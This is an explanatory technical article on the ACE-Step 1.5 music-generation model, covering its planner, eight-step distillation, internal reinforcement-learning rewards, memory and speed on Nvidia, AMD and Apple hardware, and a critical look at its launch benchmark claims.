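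All three sizes of planner were trained on the same data, so Gong attributes the differences between them to capacity alone. The developers rate the 4-billion-parameter version "strong" at composing, understanding audio and copying a melody. The 1.7-billion version, which is the default, gets "medium" for all three. The smallest gets "medium" for composing and understanding audio but "weak" for copying a melody. The developers don't give test scores to support these ratings. Gong recommends the larger versions for unusual styles and instruments.

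### Running without the planner

Users can switch the planner off. The diffusion transformer then has silence in its source input and has to generate the melody and arrangement from the caption and lyrics alone. The user also has to supply the details that the planner would have chosen. DiffSynth-Studio's example loads no planner and specifies a 160-second song in B minor at 100 beats per minute. If the user leaves the settings blank, the program uses the same key and tempo, 4/4 time and a length of 60 seconds for every song, so a slow ballad and a dance track would both get 100 beats per minute.

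Skipping the planner probably affects very short prompts most, because nothing expands them into a fuller description. Someone who already knows the tempo, key and style they want loses less and gets the song sooner. In covers and repainting, the existing recording supplies much of what the planner would have provided.

The planner can be a disadvantage with unusual requests. Gong finds that it is worse than the diffusion transformer at handling captions unlike those in its training, such as a mix of classical strings and hardcore metal. With the planner on, such a prompt is less likely to produce a pleasant surprise. Gong suggests asking for the conflicting styles one after the other, for example in a song that starts with soft strings and becomes metal halfway through.

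It is hard to judge how much the planner improves an ordinary song, because Gong and colleagues ran their main automatic comparison with the 1.7-billion-parameter planner on and published no matching results without it. This matters to people with modest computers, because the software turns the planner off by default on graphics cards with 6 GB of memory or less. Gong's recommended set-up for under 4 GB, the figure in the launch claims, also leaves it out.

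## How the model was made fast and trained to follow instructions

After fine-tuning, ACE-Step's diffusion transformer still needed about 50 steps to generate a song. Gong and colleagues cut this to eight in the turbo version through *distillation*, in which a slow "teacher" model helps train a fast "student". They also designed two rewards for reinforcement learning, one to improve how the model sings lyrics and one to improve the planner's sketches. Both rewards come from the model's internal calculations.

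### Why 50 steps take 100 passes

In each step, the whole song passes through the diffusion transformer, which has about 2 billion parameters. The four-minute synth-pop song has 3,000 positions, so at the usual estimate of two arithmetic operations per parameter for each position, one pass takes roughly 12 trillion operations.

The steps must be small because the early predictions are vague. Many different songs could produce the same noisy input, and standard training teaches the network to predict their average, as *Fast Text-to-Audio Generation with Adversarial Post-Training* (Novack, Evans and colleagues, 2025) explains. A single step from pure noise would therefore produce a blur of many songs. After a small step, fewer songs fit the input, so the next prediction is more definite.

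Running an ordinary model for fewer steps therefore works badly. Novack and colleagues tried this with Stable Audio Open, an open model that generates sound effects and short musical clips. On a measure of distance from real recordings, where lower is better, the model scored 78 with 100 steps, 82 with 50 and 143 with eight.

The base and SFT models also use *classifier-free guidance*, which makes the music follow the request more closely but doubles the work. The network runs twice in each step, once with the user's request and once with a blank one. The software treats the difference between the two predictions as the effect of the request, and exaggerates it:

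v = v(blank) + w × [v(request) − v(blank)]

The guidance scale w is 7 by default in ACE-Step. If the network predicts 0.2 for one value in the latent without the request and 0.3 with it, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. Each guided step needs both predictions, so 50 steps take 100 passes through the network. At w = 1 the prediction without the request cancels out, so the second pass is unnecessary. Guidance can also make outputs less varied and exaggerate their features, which researchers call over-saturation.

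### Training the eight-step student

In the simplest form of distillation, the student copies the teacher's output for each particular piece of noise. ACE-Step's method is more flexible because the student's songs need to resemble the teacher's only as a group, so the two can make different songs from the same noise. The method builds on DMD2 (DMD stands for distribution matching distillation), which Yin, Gharbi and colleagues developed for images in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024).

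For music, one round of training works roughly like this:

1. The student generates a latent in a few steps.
2. The program adds some noise back to it.
3. Two other networks predict the direction from this noisy latent to clean music. One is the teacher, which stays fixed. The other, the "fake" model, trains continually on the student's own output.
4. The program adjusts the student according to the difference between the two predictions.

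Suppose the student's songs have a metallic hiss. The fake model learns to predict the hiss, but the teacher doesn't, so the difference between their predictions shows how to change the songs to remove it. This only works if the fake model accurately tracks the student's output as the student changes. Yin and colleagues found that training became unstable when it didn't, and fixed this by updating the fake model five times for every update of the student.

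The teacher's predictions include guidance, while those of the fake model do not. *Decoupled DMD* (2025), a paper from Alibaba and the Chinese University of Hong Kong that ACE-Step also builds on, splits the resulting training signal into two parts:

guided teacher − fake = [teacher − fake] + (w − 1) × [teacher with request − teacher without]

The first part is the correction just described, and the second is pure guidance. In tests on image models, training with guidance alone soon produced good pictures in a few steps, but then the colours became too strong and training collapsed. Training with the correction alone was stable but gave worse pictures. According to the paper, guidance is mainly what reduces the number of steps, and the correction keeps training stable. The researchers got the best results when they limited guidance to details the student had not yet settled and applied the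 correction at every noise level.

Turbo can skip guidance when it generates a song because the student has already learned to produce guided output. But users can no longer adjust the guidance scale, a limitation that Yin and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

Gong and colleagues also added a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell real music from the student's, much like the one in the autoencoder's adversarial training. It works on latents, so the program doesn't have to decode every attempt into sound. They cite Novack and colleagues for the design. Novack's group found that a discriminator trained only to judge realism made their model follow prompts poorly, so they also trained it to recognise recordings paired with the wrong caption. The ACE-Step paper doesn't mention whether its discriminator was also trained this way.

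### Varying the shift

With only eight steps, it matters how they are spaced. A setting called *shift* controls this. If n is the share of noise at some point in an evenly spaced schedule, the usual formula for the shifted share is:

n′ = s·n / [1 + (s − 1)·n]

The table gives the share of noise at the start of each step.

| Shift | Step 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
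| 1 | 100% | 88% | 75% | 63% | 50% | 38% | 25% | 13% |
| 2 | 100% | 93% | 86% | 77% | 67% | 55% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 90% | 83% | 75% | 64% | 50% | 30% |

The model spends four steps on the noisier half of the process at a shift of 1, and six at a shift of 3. It settles the song's broad structure in that half, so a high shift makes the structure clearer, while a low one leaves more steps for detail. Gong warns that some of that extra detail may be noise.

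During distillation, Gong and colleagues picked the shift at random from 1, 2 and 3. They argue that a fixed shift exposes the networks to too narrow a range of half-finished songs, which causes overfitting and makes the discriminator's feedback less stable.

The developers also released versions distilled at a single shift, so users can test this. Gong describes the shift-1 version as richer in detail but worse at following the request, and the shift-3 version as clearer but sometimes "dry", with sparse arrangements. Gong considers the mixed version the best balanced and recommends it as the default. These are a developer's impressions, and no published scores support them. A fourth, experimental version accepts any shift from 1 to 5.

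### The "100×" and "200×" claims

The introduction to the ACE-Step 1.5 paper claims a speed-up of "over 100×", and a later passage claims 200×. Neither gives a baseline. Counting passes through the transformer suggests a much smaller gain:

| Version | Steps | Passes per step | Total passes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base or SFT, with guidance | 50 | 2 | 100 | – |
| Turbo | 8 | 1 | 8 | 12.5× |
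| Turbo at the lowest step count in the paper | 4 | 1 | 4 | 25× |

Yin and colleagues count in the same way. They credit their four-step image model with 25 times fewer passes than its 50-step teacher.

The saving in time is likely to be smaller, because the planner, text encoder and decoder take as long as before. When Novack and colleagues went from 50 steps to eight unguided ones, their model ran about 8.3 times as fast. They too advertise a 100-fold speed-up, but they name the baseline, the original Stable Audio Open with 100 steps and a transformer three times the size. By their published timings, the eight-step version is only about 44 times as fast as that baseline.

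ACE-Step's reported timing also conflicts with the 200× figure if the baseline is the 50-step model. Gong and colleagues report that turbo generates 240 seconds of music in about one second on an Nvidia A100. Turbo makes eight passes in that time, so the 50-step model's 100 passes should take about 12.5 seconds, whereas a 200-fold speed-up would require them to take 200 seconds. Version 1.0 is an unlikely baseline too, since it needed only about 15 seconds to generate a four-minute song on a consumer card.

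The figure may compare generation time with playing time. Generating 240 seconds of music in about one second is roughly 240 times faster than real time, but that ratio doesn't measure how much faster distillation made the model.

### How a student can beat its teacher

Gong and colleagues also claim that the student sounds better than its teacher. This is possible because the student learns from more than the teacher's output.

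The discriminator compares the student's songs with real music, so it can correct faults that the teacher would pass on. Yin and colleagues tested this on small images, using a distance score where lower is better. Their teacher scored 2.32 after 511 passes. A one-pass student scored 2.61 without a discriminator and 1.51 with one. Longer training with the discriminator lowered the student's score to 1.28, below the 1.36 the teacher achieved with a different sampling method.

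The student can also avoid some of the teacher's errors. The teacher follows a curved path from noise to music in straight steps, so it drifts slightly off course. Distribution matching evaluates the student's end result, so the student doesn't have to retrace the teacher's path. In DMD2, the student is also trained on its own partly denoised output and can learn to correct its earlier mistakes, whereas the teacher was trained only on real examples mixed with noise.

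The closest comparison for audio is a 14-person listening test by Novack and colleagues. It included Presto, a distillation method that, like ACE-Step's, combines distribution matching with a discriminator. Listeners rated the quality of Presto's eight-step output 4.0 out of 5, against 3.7 for the original model's 50-step output, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they rated Presto's output lower for variety, at 2.7 against 3.1.

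In the ACE-Step project's table of models, Gong and colleagues rate turbo above SFT for quality and rate both "medium" for diversity. For the larger XL models of April 2026, they rate the quality of both versions "very high". They published no side-by-side test. Gong's guide also makes more cautious claims than the paper. In it, Gong writes that SFT may sound slightly less clear than turbo because errors build up over 50 steps, but that it renders detail and interprets requests better.

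Newer methods rely even more on real data. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) describes a model trained first by distillation and then with a discriminator, so that the teacher's weaknesses no longer limit the result. For images and video, *DMAD* (2026) replaces the comparison of two predictions with a discriminator with two outputs, one for resemblance to the teacher's samples and one for resemblance to real data.

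### A reward for singing the right words

Gong and colleagues designed the *Attention Alignment Score* for the diffusion transformer. The score measures whether the transformer's cross-attention weights form a clear path through the lyrics, from the first word to the last.

Here is an invented example for a four-second line. Each row shows how the attention to one word is spread over time.

| Word | 0–1 s | 1–2 s | 2–3 s | 3–4 s |
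|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| lights | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| never | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| sleep | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The score combines three properties:

- **Coverage** is the share of words with a clear peak. "Never" has none, perhaps because the singer skipped or mumbled it, so coverage is three out of four.
- **Monotonicity** measures whether the words come in order. The three peaks here do, but the score would fall if "sleep" peaked before "lights".
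- **Path confidence** is the average weight along the best path through the table. Here it is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.25 + 0.70) / 4, or about 0.61.

The program finds the path with dynamic time warping, a standard method for matching two sequences that run at different speeds. It also checks that the weights agree in both directions, from words to moments and from moments to words. The paper doesn't explain how the three properties combine into one number.

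To train the transformer on this reward, the team used a method from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*. The model generates several songs for the same request, and each gets a value r between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average song. In the simplest version, training then minimises:

r × (new − v)² + (1 − r) × (2 × old − new − v)²

Here "old" and "new" are the model's predictions before and after the update, and v is the direction that leads to the song. The first term pulls the new prediction towards v if the song is good, and the second pushes it away from v if the song is bad. If the old prediction is 0.5 and a song with r = 0 has v = 0.7, the expression is smallest when the new prediction is 0.3, on the opposite side of 0.5.

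Zheng and colleagues found that an image model collapsed when they trained it only on its better outputs, so the worse outputs matter too. The method also works without guidance, which suits a distilled model. It raised an unguided model's score from 0.24 to 0.98 on a test of whether pictures match their prompts.

Gong and colleagues report that their alignment score has a correlation of over 95% with human judgements of whether lyrics and audio are in time. They don't report how many songs or listeners they used, what the listeners rated, or whether the songs came from before or after training on the score. The last detail matters because a measure can work well until a model is trained to maximise it. The transformer might learn to produce tidy attention weights without singing any better. The score also doesn't measure the sound itself, so a mispronounced word at the right moment could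 still score well.

### A reward for the planner

Gong and colleagues checked the audio codes the planner generates by using its "listener" mode, in which it describes existing codes. If the codes suit a request for an accordion waltz, the planner should be able to recognise an accordion waltz in them.

The obvious measure is the probability the model gives to the caption after reading the codes. But this favours vague captions, because "a catchy pop song" is fairly likely whatever the codes contain. The team used *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) instead, which measures how much the codes raise the caption's probability:

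PMI = log p(caption | codes) − log p(caption)

Suppose the codes do represent an accordion waltz. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, three captions might compare as follows:

| Caption | p(caption) | p(caption given codes) | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pleasant song with a steady rhythm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.7 |
| A slow waltz for accordion and double bass | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 6.9 |
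| A fast surf-rock song with electric guitar | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | −2.3 |

The vague caption has by far the highest plain probability, but the specific, correct caption has the highest PMI because the codes make it 1,000 times more likely. The surf-rock caption is just as specific, but its PMI is below zero because it doesn't fit the codes.

The correction matters because the planner rewrites the user's description before it writes the codes. Without the correction, the planner could earn a high reward by making every description vague. The team trained the planner with GRPO, as they had the captioner. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which cancels any term that is the same for every attempt, so the correction would have no effect if all the attempts used the same caption.

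The final reward for a sketch gives 50% of the weight to style, 30% to lyrics and 20% to details such as tempo and key. The paper calls the weighting "dynamic" but doesn't explain how it changes.

This reward has a similar weakness to the attention score. The planner both writes and interprets the codes, and the reward doesn't check the finished sound, so the planner could learn to write codes that it interprets as an accordion but that the diffusion transformer turns into something else.

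### Whether internal rewards remove outside bias

Gong and colleagues argue that rewards of this kind eliminate "the biases inherent in external reward models or human preferences". This is true in the narrow sense that no outside system scores the songs during this last stage of training, so the model can't learn such a system's bias toward, for example, loud choruses.

But the internal rewards depend on what the model learned earlier, and outside judgements shaped much of that through Gemini's captions and the separately trained reward models used to label and select the songs. If Gemini had labelled a regional style simply as "folk", the planner would have learned to associate that sound with "folk", and PMI would then reward it for doing so. The 50/30/20 weighting is also a human preference, which the paper justifies as putting "artistic nuance" first.

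The attention score is less vulnerable to mistaken captions because it measures the timing of the lyrics, not the style. It still depends on a transformer trained on automatic transcripts and on the assumption that good singing goes through the words in order. Overlapping backing vocals might lower the score even when they sound right.

### Which released models had reinforcement learning

According to the project's table, all three planners were trained with reinforcement learning, and the base, SFT and turbo transformers and their three XL counterparts were not. Users can therefore download a planner trained with the PMI reward, but none of the listed transformers was trained with the attention score.

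In February 2026, Gong and colleagues also listed a transformer called "turbo-rl" in a table as "to be released". A copy of that table on the website AlphaNeural has a tick for it under reinforcement learning. The later version of the table omits the model.

The launch evaluation doesn't show what effect this training had either. Gong and colleagues ran it with the 1.7-billion-parameter planner and a distilled transformer, and labelled the set-up "no RL". The label probably refers only to the transformer, since the released planner was trained with reinforcement learning. The paper says that training on the attention score reduces "hallucinations", but it gives no before-and-after figures for hallucinations or for the planner's reward.

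Users can still use the attention score to choose between songs. Gong suggests generating two, four or eight versions at once, using the score to shortlist those with the most accurate lyrics, and making the final choice by ear. This is less risky than training on the score, because the transformer doesn't change and so can't learn to exploit it.

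## The release, and running the model on ordinary and AMD hardware

Gong and colleagues had the code and a project page for ACE-Step 1.5 online by late January 2026, and they submitted their paper on 31 January. On 4 February, the chip maker AMD (2026) announced "day zero support" for the model on its Ryzen AI processors and Radeon graphics cards. The phrase usually means support from the day of release, but the code had already been public for at least four days. AMD's instructions start from a ready-made workflow in ComfyUI, so ComfyUI must have added the model by then.

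### The files and the licence

At launch, users could download the code, the autoencoder, the base, SFT and turbo transformers, and planners with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Gong and colleagues marked the 4-billion-parameter planner "to be released" in an early version of their instructions and listed it as available in a later model card. The release also included tools for training LoRAs, a web interface that runs on the user's computer, and an API. The developers did not release the music they trained the model on.

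The program installs with a few typed commands and downloads the models the first time it runs. The developers now also offer Windows and Mac packages that include the other software it needs. They warn that several websites with similar names are fakes, and tell users not to pay them.

The MIT licence allows companies to build the software into closed commercial products. Its only condition is that copies keep the copyright and licence notice. The software comes without a warranty, so a company that builds a product on ACE-Step has no claim on the developers if something goes wrong.

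The code has a licence file, but the separate download page for the weights had only an "MIT" label when the developer adapting the model for Apple computers wrote *Please add a LICENSE file to the weights repo*. The MIT text covers "the Software and associated documentation files", and it isn't obvious that this includes weights stored elsewhere. Some files in the weights repo begin with a notice for a different licence, Apache 2.0, which also permits commercial use. The label and model card make the developers' intention fairly clear, but a cautious company might still want it confirmed in writing.

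The MIT licence covers the model, not the songs people make with it. The model card says users may sell their songs, but the developers can't promise that a song won't resemble somebody else's. Gong and colleagues list accidental copyright infringement among the model's risks. They ask users to check that their songs are original, disclose the use of AI and get permission before adapting protected material, though the licence doesn't require any of this.

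### How much memory the model needs

Only a reduced version of ACE-Step 1.5 runs in the claimed "less than 4GB" of graphics memory. The weights of the standard diffusion transformer take up about 4.7 GB by the developers' figure, so they don't fit on a 4 GB card in their normal form. At two bytes per parameter, the default planner adds about 3.4 GB and the text encoder 1.2 GB. The total is more than 9 GB, not counting the decoder and the working memory for the song.

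The software has two ways to fit this onto smaller cards. *Quantisation* stores each weight in one byte instead of two, which cuts the transformer to roughly 2.4 GB but loses some precision. *Offloading* keeps parts of the system in the computer's main memory and moves them to the graphics card only when they are needed, which takes extra time.

The program checks the card's memory when it starts and chooses its settings accordingly. The table gives the defaults in ACE-Step's *GPU Compatibility Guide*.

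| Graphics memory | Default planner (parameters) | Longest song | Songs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 GB | None | 6 min | 1 |
| 4–6 GB | None | 10 min | 1 |
| 6–8 GB | 0.6 billion | 8 min | 2 |
| 8–12 GB | 0.6 billion | 8 min | 2 |
| 12–16 GB | 1.7 billion | 8 min | 4 |
| 16–20 GB | 1.7 billion | 8 min | 4 |
| 20–24 GB | 1.7 billion | 8 min | 8 |
| 24 GB or more | 4 billion | 10 min | 8 |

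A 4 GB card can therefore run the transformer and decoder without the planner, using compressed weights and generating one song at a time. The decoder may have to run on the CPU, which is slower. DiffSynth-Studio's documentation lists a lower minimum of 3 GB, also without the planner. The 4 GB claim is believable for the transformer and decoder, but it doesn't describe the full system.

Cards with 6 to 12 GB of memory, which are common in home computers, run the smallest and lowest-rated planner. The 1.7-billion-parameter planner, which the developers used in their main automatic comparison, becomes the default only at 12 GB. Below 20 GB, the software also uses quantisation and offloading by default. The larger XL transformers need at least 12 GB even with both.

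These limits are cautious defaults, and users can override most of them. The developers invite owners to report cards that can handle more. The code includes a test that caps a large card's memory to imitate a small card. This test can show whether the model fits, but not how fast it would run, because the large card's processor still does the computing. The developers give no generation times for a real 4 GB or 6 GB card.

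### Speed on Nvidia cards

The headline speeds come from much bigger cards. Gong and colleagues report generating a full song in under two seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, and in under ten seconds on an RTX 3090, a high-end consumer card from 2020 with 24 GB of memory. Their abstract gives these times just before the 4 GB figure, so readers could easily assume they describe the same set-up. In the introduction, they do combine speed with low memory, claiming generation in under a second on consumer cards with less than 4 GB. If a 3090 needs close to ten seconds, a 4 GB card can't produce a full song in under one, though the claim might hold for a short clip.

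ComfyUI reports about one second for a four-minute song on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top consumer card, and also gives the under-ten-second figure for the 3090. Neither ComfyUI nor Gong and colleagues says whether the planner was on. Gong and colleagues' download page gives a range of 0.5 to 10 seconds on the A100, depending on the planner and the number of refining steps.

A rough calculation suggests that the fastest times leave the planner out. To generate each audio code, the card has to read all of the planner's weights, which take up 3.4 GB at the default size. An A100 can read at most about 2,000 GB per second, so it can read the weights about 600 times per second. A four-minute song needs 1,200 codes, which would take at least two seconds. The RTX 5090's memory is slightly slower. A time of one second is possible with the default planner only if the testers compressed its weights or generated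 several songs at once and averaged the time.

The figure for the 3090 could include the planner's running time. The 3090's memory is a little under half as fast as the A100's, so writing the codes would take at least four and a half seconds, leaving about five for everything else.

Even with the planner on, these waits are short enough to make generating several versions of a song practical. ComfyUI warns that the model "can be inconsistent" and recommends making 8 or 16 versions and keeping the best. It also suggests starting with songs of 90 to 120 seconds, because results become less reliable past three minutes. Version 1.0 was also inconsistent, but extra attempts now take much less time.

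### Training a LoRA at home

Gong and colleagues advertise "one-click" LoRA training that takes an hour for eight songs on an RTX 3090 and uses 12 GB of memory. In the project's tutorial, ACE-Step gives 16 GB as the minimum, recommends at least 20 GB, and says training typically uses about 17 GB. The process described there also takes longer, presumably because the hour covers only the training and most of the user's work comes before it.

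Each song needs an audio file, its lyrics and a description, preferably with the tempo and key. Users without written lyrics can transcribe them with a speech recogniser, but the tutorial requires them to correct the result by hand. The planner can write the descriptions, but it tends to make up the tempo and key, so the tutorial sends users to a separate website for those. Yet the project's download page lists extracting tempo and key from audio among the model's features. The program's buttons for transcribing and formatting lyrics don't work yet, also because the planner tends to make things up.

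The program then converts the songs into a form it can train on. Users may have to restart it several times to free up memory. The tutorial suggests about 800 training passes through the collection for 10 to 20 songs, and about 500 for 100 songs.

LoKr, a different kind of add-on that stores its changes to the model more compactly, cuts an hour of training to about five minutes, according to the tutorial. The developers don't compare how well the two kinds capture a style. Side-Step, a training program made by ACE-Step users, works on graphics cards with only 8 GB of memory.

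ComfyUI presents LoRAs as a way for musicians to capture their own sound without sending recordings to a company. The software does not check whose recordings are used. The tutorial's example is an album by the Japanese musician Nayutalien, chosen by a developer who is a fan. The tutorial tells readers to use their own music instead, and says the example will be taken down if the rights holder objects.

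### Setting it up on an AMD computer

Like most AI programs, ACE-Step uses a code library called PyTorch, which runs its heavy calculations through software from the graphics card's maker. Nvidia's software is called CUDA and AMD's is called ROCm. Researchers usually write for CUDA first. The developers' early instructions recommended an Nvidia card and didn't explain how to use an AMD one. Their standard setup installed the CUDA version of PyTorch and could overwrite a working ROCm version on an AMD computer.

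AMD's announcement avoids that installation altogether. It uses ROCm 7.2 and the desktop version of ComfyUI for Windows, which already includes ROCm support. AMD lists three steps:

1. Update the graphics driver to AMD's newest Adrenalin Edition.
2. Install the desktop version of ComfyUI.
3. Go to the audio templates in ComfyUI and pick "ACE Step 1.5 Turbo AIO".

ComfyUI then offers to download the model. The user types a style and lyrics and starts the run. After the download, the model works offline, with no fees or limits on the number of songs.

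Unlike the developers' own program, ComfyUI did not support covers or repainting at launch, so an AMD owner who followed the three steps could generate new songs but not edit them. The developers have since added AMD support to their program, with a separate start-up script for ROCm on Windows.

### What AMD's support consisted of

TweakTown's *AI music generation comes to AMD Ryzen AI processors and Radeon GPUs* reports that the model has "been optimized" for AMD hardware. AMD's announcement says that ROCm works inside ComfyUI and that ComfyUI runs ACE-Step. It does not describe any change to the model or any code written specially for it. As far as AMD has explained, the support consists of general software that also runs many other models.

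That software was fairly new. Malik's *How to setup ComfyUI AI Image Generation on your AMD RDNA 4* explains that owners of AMD's newest graphics cards had needed Linux or a workaround to use ROCm before version 7.1.1 brought full PyTorch support to Windows. For Ryzen AI chips, AMD's *Install PyTorch and ComfyUI on ROCm 7.9.0* described a way to run ComfyUI on Windows in October 2025, more than three months before ACE-Step 1.5 came out. Despite its higher number, version 7.9.0 is older than 7.2. Without this earlier work, AMD could hardly have offered a three-step installation within days of the release.

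TweakTown's summary also wrongly calls ACE-Step 1.5 "AMD's open-source" model, when it comes from ACE Studio and StepFun. AMD does not claim the model as its own in its post, and it attributes to the project both the statements about the model's quality and the claim that all the training music was royalty-free.

Ryzen AI chips contain an ordinary processor, a graphics processor and a neural processing unit (NPU), which runs AI calculations on little power. ACE-Step runs on the graphics processor. The name "Ryzen AI" might lead buyers to expect a music model to use the NPU, but AMD's announcement never mentions the NPU. AMD's separate guide to running ComfyUI on the Ryzen AI Max+ shows ROCm and PyTorch using the chip's built-in Radeon 8060S graphics, and ACE-Step runs the same way.

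### How fast it runs on AMD hardware

AMD says the model generates music about 4 times as fast as real time on the Radeon AI PRO R9700, a professional graphics card with 32 GB of memory, and about 1.8 times as fast on the Ryzen AI Max+. TweakTown gives the underlying times as 30 and 66 seconds for a two-minute song. The table converts all the figures to a 240-second song, assuming that a song twice as long takes twice as long to generate.

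| Hardware | Source | Time for a 240-second song |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Gong and colleagues | About 1 s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | ComfyUI | About 1 s |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | Gong and colleagues, ComfyUI | Under 10 s |
| AMD Radeon AI PRO R9700 | AMD | About 60 s |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ | AMD | About 132 s |

If the figures are taken at face value, the 3090 is at least six times as fast as the R9700. The hardware can't explain most of that gap. The 3090's memory is about one and a half times as fast, but the card is five years older and has lower peak computing power for AI.

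The testers probably measured different things. AMD doesn't say whether its times include the planner or the first loading of the model, and either could add many seconds. AMD used ComfyUI, while the developers presumably used their own program. The model may also run less efficiently on AMD cards with ROCm than on Nvidia cards with CUDA. A fair comparison would run the same program with the same settings on both cards. ACE-Step's code includes a tool that times the planner, transformer and decoder separately, which would show where the difference lies. Independent timings on AMD hardware are hard to find, so AMD's numbers are hard to check.

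The figure for the Ryzen AI Max+ is also a poor guide to the speed of an ordinary Ryzen AI laptop. AMD lists up to 40 graphics compute units, the blocks that do the calculations, for the top chip in the Max+ line. The Ryzen AI 9 HX 370, a more typical chip for a good laptop, has 16. If speed fell in proportion, the HX 370 would run at about 0.7 times real time and need five and a half minutes for a four-minute song. That would still be usable, but generating 16 versions to choose from would take an hour and a half.

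The Max+'s graphics processor shares the computer's main memory and can use about 94 GB of it, according to AMD's ComfyUI guide. That is far more than any consumer graphics card has, and enough for every version of ACE-Step, including the largest planner. AMD describes the chip's advantage as "capacity and flexibility, not raw speed".

### Apple and Intel computers

The first release ran on Macs, but the developers warned that it would be slower than on an Nvidia card. They later added start-up scripts that use MLX, Apple's software for running AI models on its own chips. Other companies have built products on the model, such as HighRoad Software's *SongForge*, a Mac app that runs a compressed version of ACE-Step 1.5. In the company's test, the app made a dance track of 2 minutes 13 seconds in 70 seconds, or about 1.9 times real-time speed. The company stresses that this was a single run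 and that the time depends on the Mac and the song.

Gong and colleagues list Intel graphics cards as supported but publish no speeds for them. A version of the model rewritten in the programming language C++ runs without PyTorch, and a plug-in built on it lets musicians generate songs inside their recording software. According to Gong and colleagues, the plug-in runs on Nvidia and Apple graphics, on an ordinary processor, and through Vulkan, a graphics standard that AMD, Intel and Nvidia cards all support. AMD owners can therefore run ACE-Step without ROCm.

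## How good the songs are: launch figures and later listening tests

In their abstract, Gong and colleagues claim that ACE-Step 1.5 achieves "quality beyond most commercial music models" on commonly used measures. Those measures come from SongEval and AudioBox, two programs that predict how people would rate a recording. In May 2026, music professionals who listened to full songs rated the model well below the leading commercial services.

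### What SongEval and AudioBox measure

SongEval is based on 2,399 full-length songs in English and Chinese, most of them AI-generated. *Song Aesthetics Evaluation with Multi-Stem Attention and Hierarchical Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) reports that there were 16 expert raters. *SongEval* (2025) reports that four people with formal musical training rated each song on a five-point scale. A network trained on their ratings predicts scores for new songs. Meta's AudioBox works similarly but also covers speech and sound effects, and its scores go up to 10.

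| Program | Score | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| SongEval | Coherence | Whether the music and emotion carry on smoothly from intro to outro |
| SongEval | Musicality | Overall enjoyment, including melody, harmony and how well voice and backing fit |
| SongEval | Memorability | How well the song stays in the mind |
| SongEval | Clarity | Whether verses, choruses and other sections are easy to recognise |
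| SongEval | Naturalness | How natural the singer's breathing and phrasing sound |
| AudioBox | Content enjoyment | How much people would enjoy listening |
| AudioBox | Content usefulness | How useful the recording would be as material for other work |
| AudioBox | Production complexity | How many elements the recording contains |
| AudioBox | Production quality | How clear and technically clean it sounds |

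A higher complexity score isn't always better, since a ballad for voice and piano should score low. Both programs also use only the audio, not the prompt or the lyrics, so an excellent surf-rock song will score high even if the user asked for an accordion waltz.

### The launch table

Gong and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write prompts and lyrics in Chinese and English for 20 musical styles. They generated songs with 11 systems and scored them with SongEval, AudioBox and two of their own reward models, one for style and one for lyrics. The table gives the main results, commercial systems first. HeartMuLa and LeVo are open models.

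| System | Enjoyment | Usefulness | Complexity | Production quality | SongEval musicality | Style match | Lyric match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v5 | 7.69 | 7.87 | 6.51 | 8.29 | 4.62 | 46.8 | 34.2 |
| Suno v4.5 | 7.63 | 7.85 | 6.22 | 8.25 | 4.51 | 40.5 | 32.7 |
| MiniMax 2.0 | 7.71 | 7.95 | 6.42 | 8.38 | 4.51 | 43.1 | 29.5 |
| Mureka V7.6 | 7.44 | 7.71 | 6.35 | 8.13 | 4.29 | 36.2 | 22.4 |
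| Udio v1.5 | 7.45 | 7.65 | 6.15 | 8.03 | 3.96 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| **ACE-Step 1.5** | 7.42 | 8.09 | 6.47 | 8.35 | 4.67 | 39.1 | 26.3 |
| HeartMuLa | 7.66 | 7.89 | 6.15 | 8.25 | 4.55 | 31.7 | 28.6 |
| DiffRhythm 2 | 7.25 | 7.61 | 6.33 | 7.99 | 3.79 | 32.1 | 3.8 |
| ACE-Step 1.0 | 7.22 | 7.52 | 6.50 | 7.76 | 3.73 | 28.5 | 0.9 |
| LeVo | 7.61 | 7.78 | 5.92 | 8.31 | 3.35 | 29.4 | −1.2 |
| YuE | 6.58 | 7.29 | 4.95 | 7.39 | 2.80 | 26.8 | −4.6 |

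On SongEval, ACE-Step 1.5 ties with Suno v5 for coherence, at 4.72. It leads by 0.05 for musicality, 0.03 for clarity and naturalness, and 0.01 for memorability. Gong and colleagues don't report the number of songs or a margin of error, so these leads could easily be due to chance. The improvement on version 1.0, nearly a full point for musicality, is much too large to be due to chance.

The claim that ACE-Step 1.5 beats most commercial models holds for eight of the nine SongEval and AudioBox scores. The exception is content enjoyment, where it scores below all five commercial systems and two of the open ones. The paper's discussion of the results omits this score. ACE-Step 1.5 ranks first on SongEval's musicality score, which is also meant to reflect enjoyment, so the two programs give conflicting estimates of how much people would like the songs.

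ACE-Step 1.5 does less well at following requests. On style and lyrics, it trails MiniMax and both versions of Suno but beats Mureka and Udio. The scorers are the developers' own, so any bias would probably favour ACE-Step. That makes its deficit against Suno more believable than its lead over the other open models. The paper doesn't explain the scores' units, but they can't be percentages because two systems have negative scores for lyrics.

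ACE-Step 1.5 ranks only fifth of the 11 systems for lyrics, behind HeartMuLa, which is also open. It does improve on version 1.0, which scored 0.9, so the praise for lyric alignment that AMD repeats in its announcement is fair by that comparison.

### The developers' blind test and checklist

Gong and colleagues also compared songs in a listening test run by StepFun, the model's co-developer. Listeners heard pairs of songs made from the same prompt and lyrics, without knowing which system had made each, and chose the better one. Their choices placed ACE-Step 1.5 between Suno v4.5 and Suno v5.

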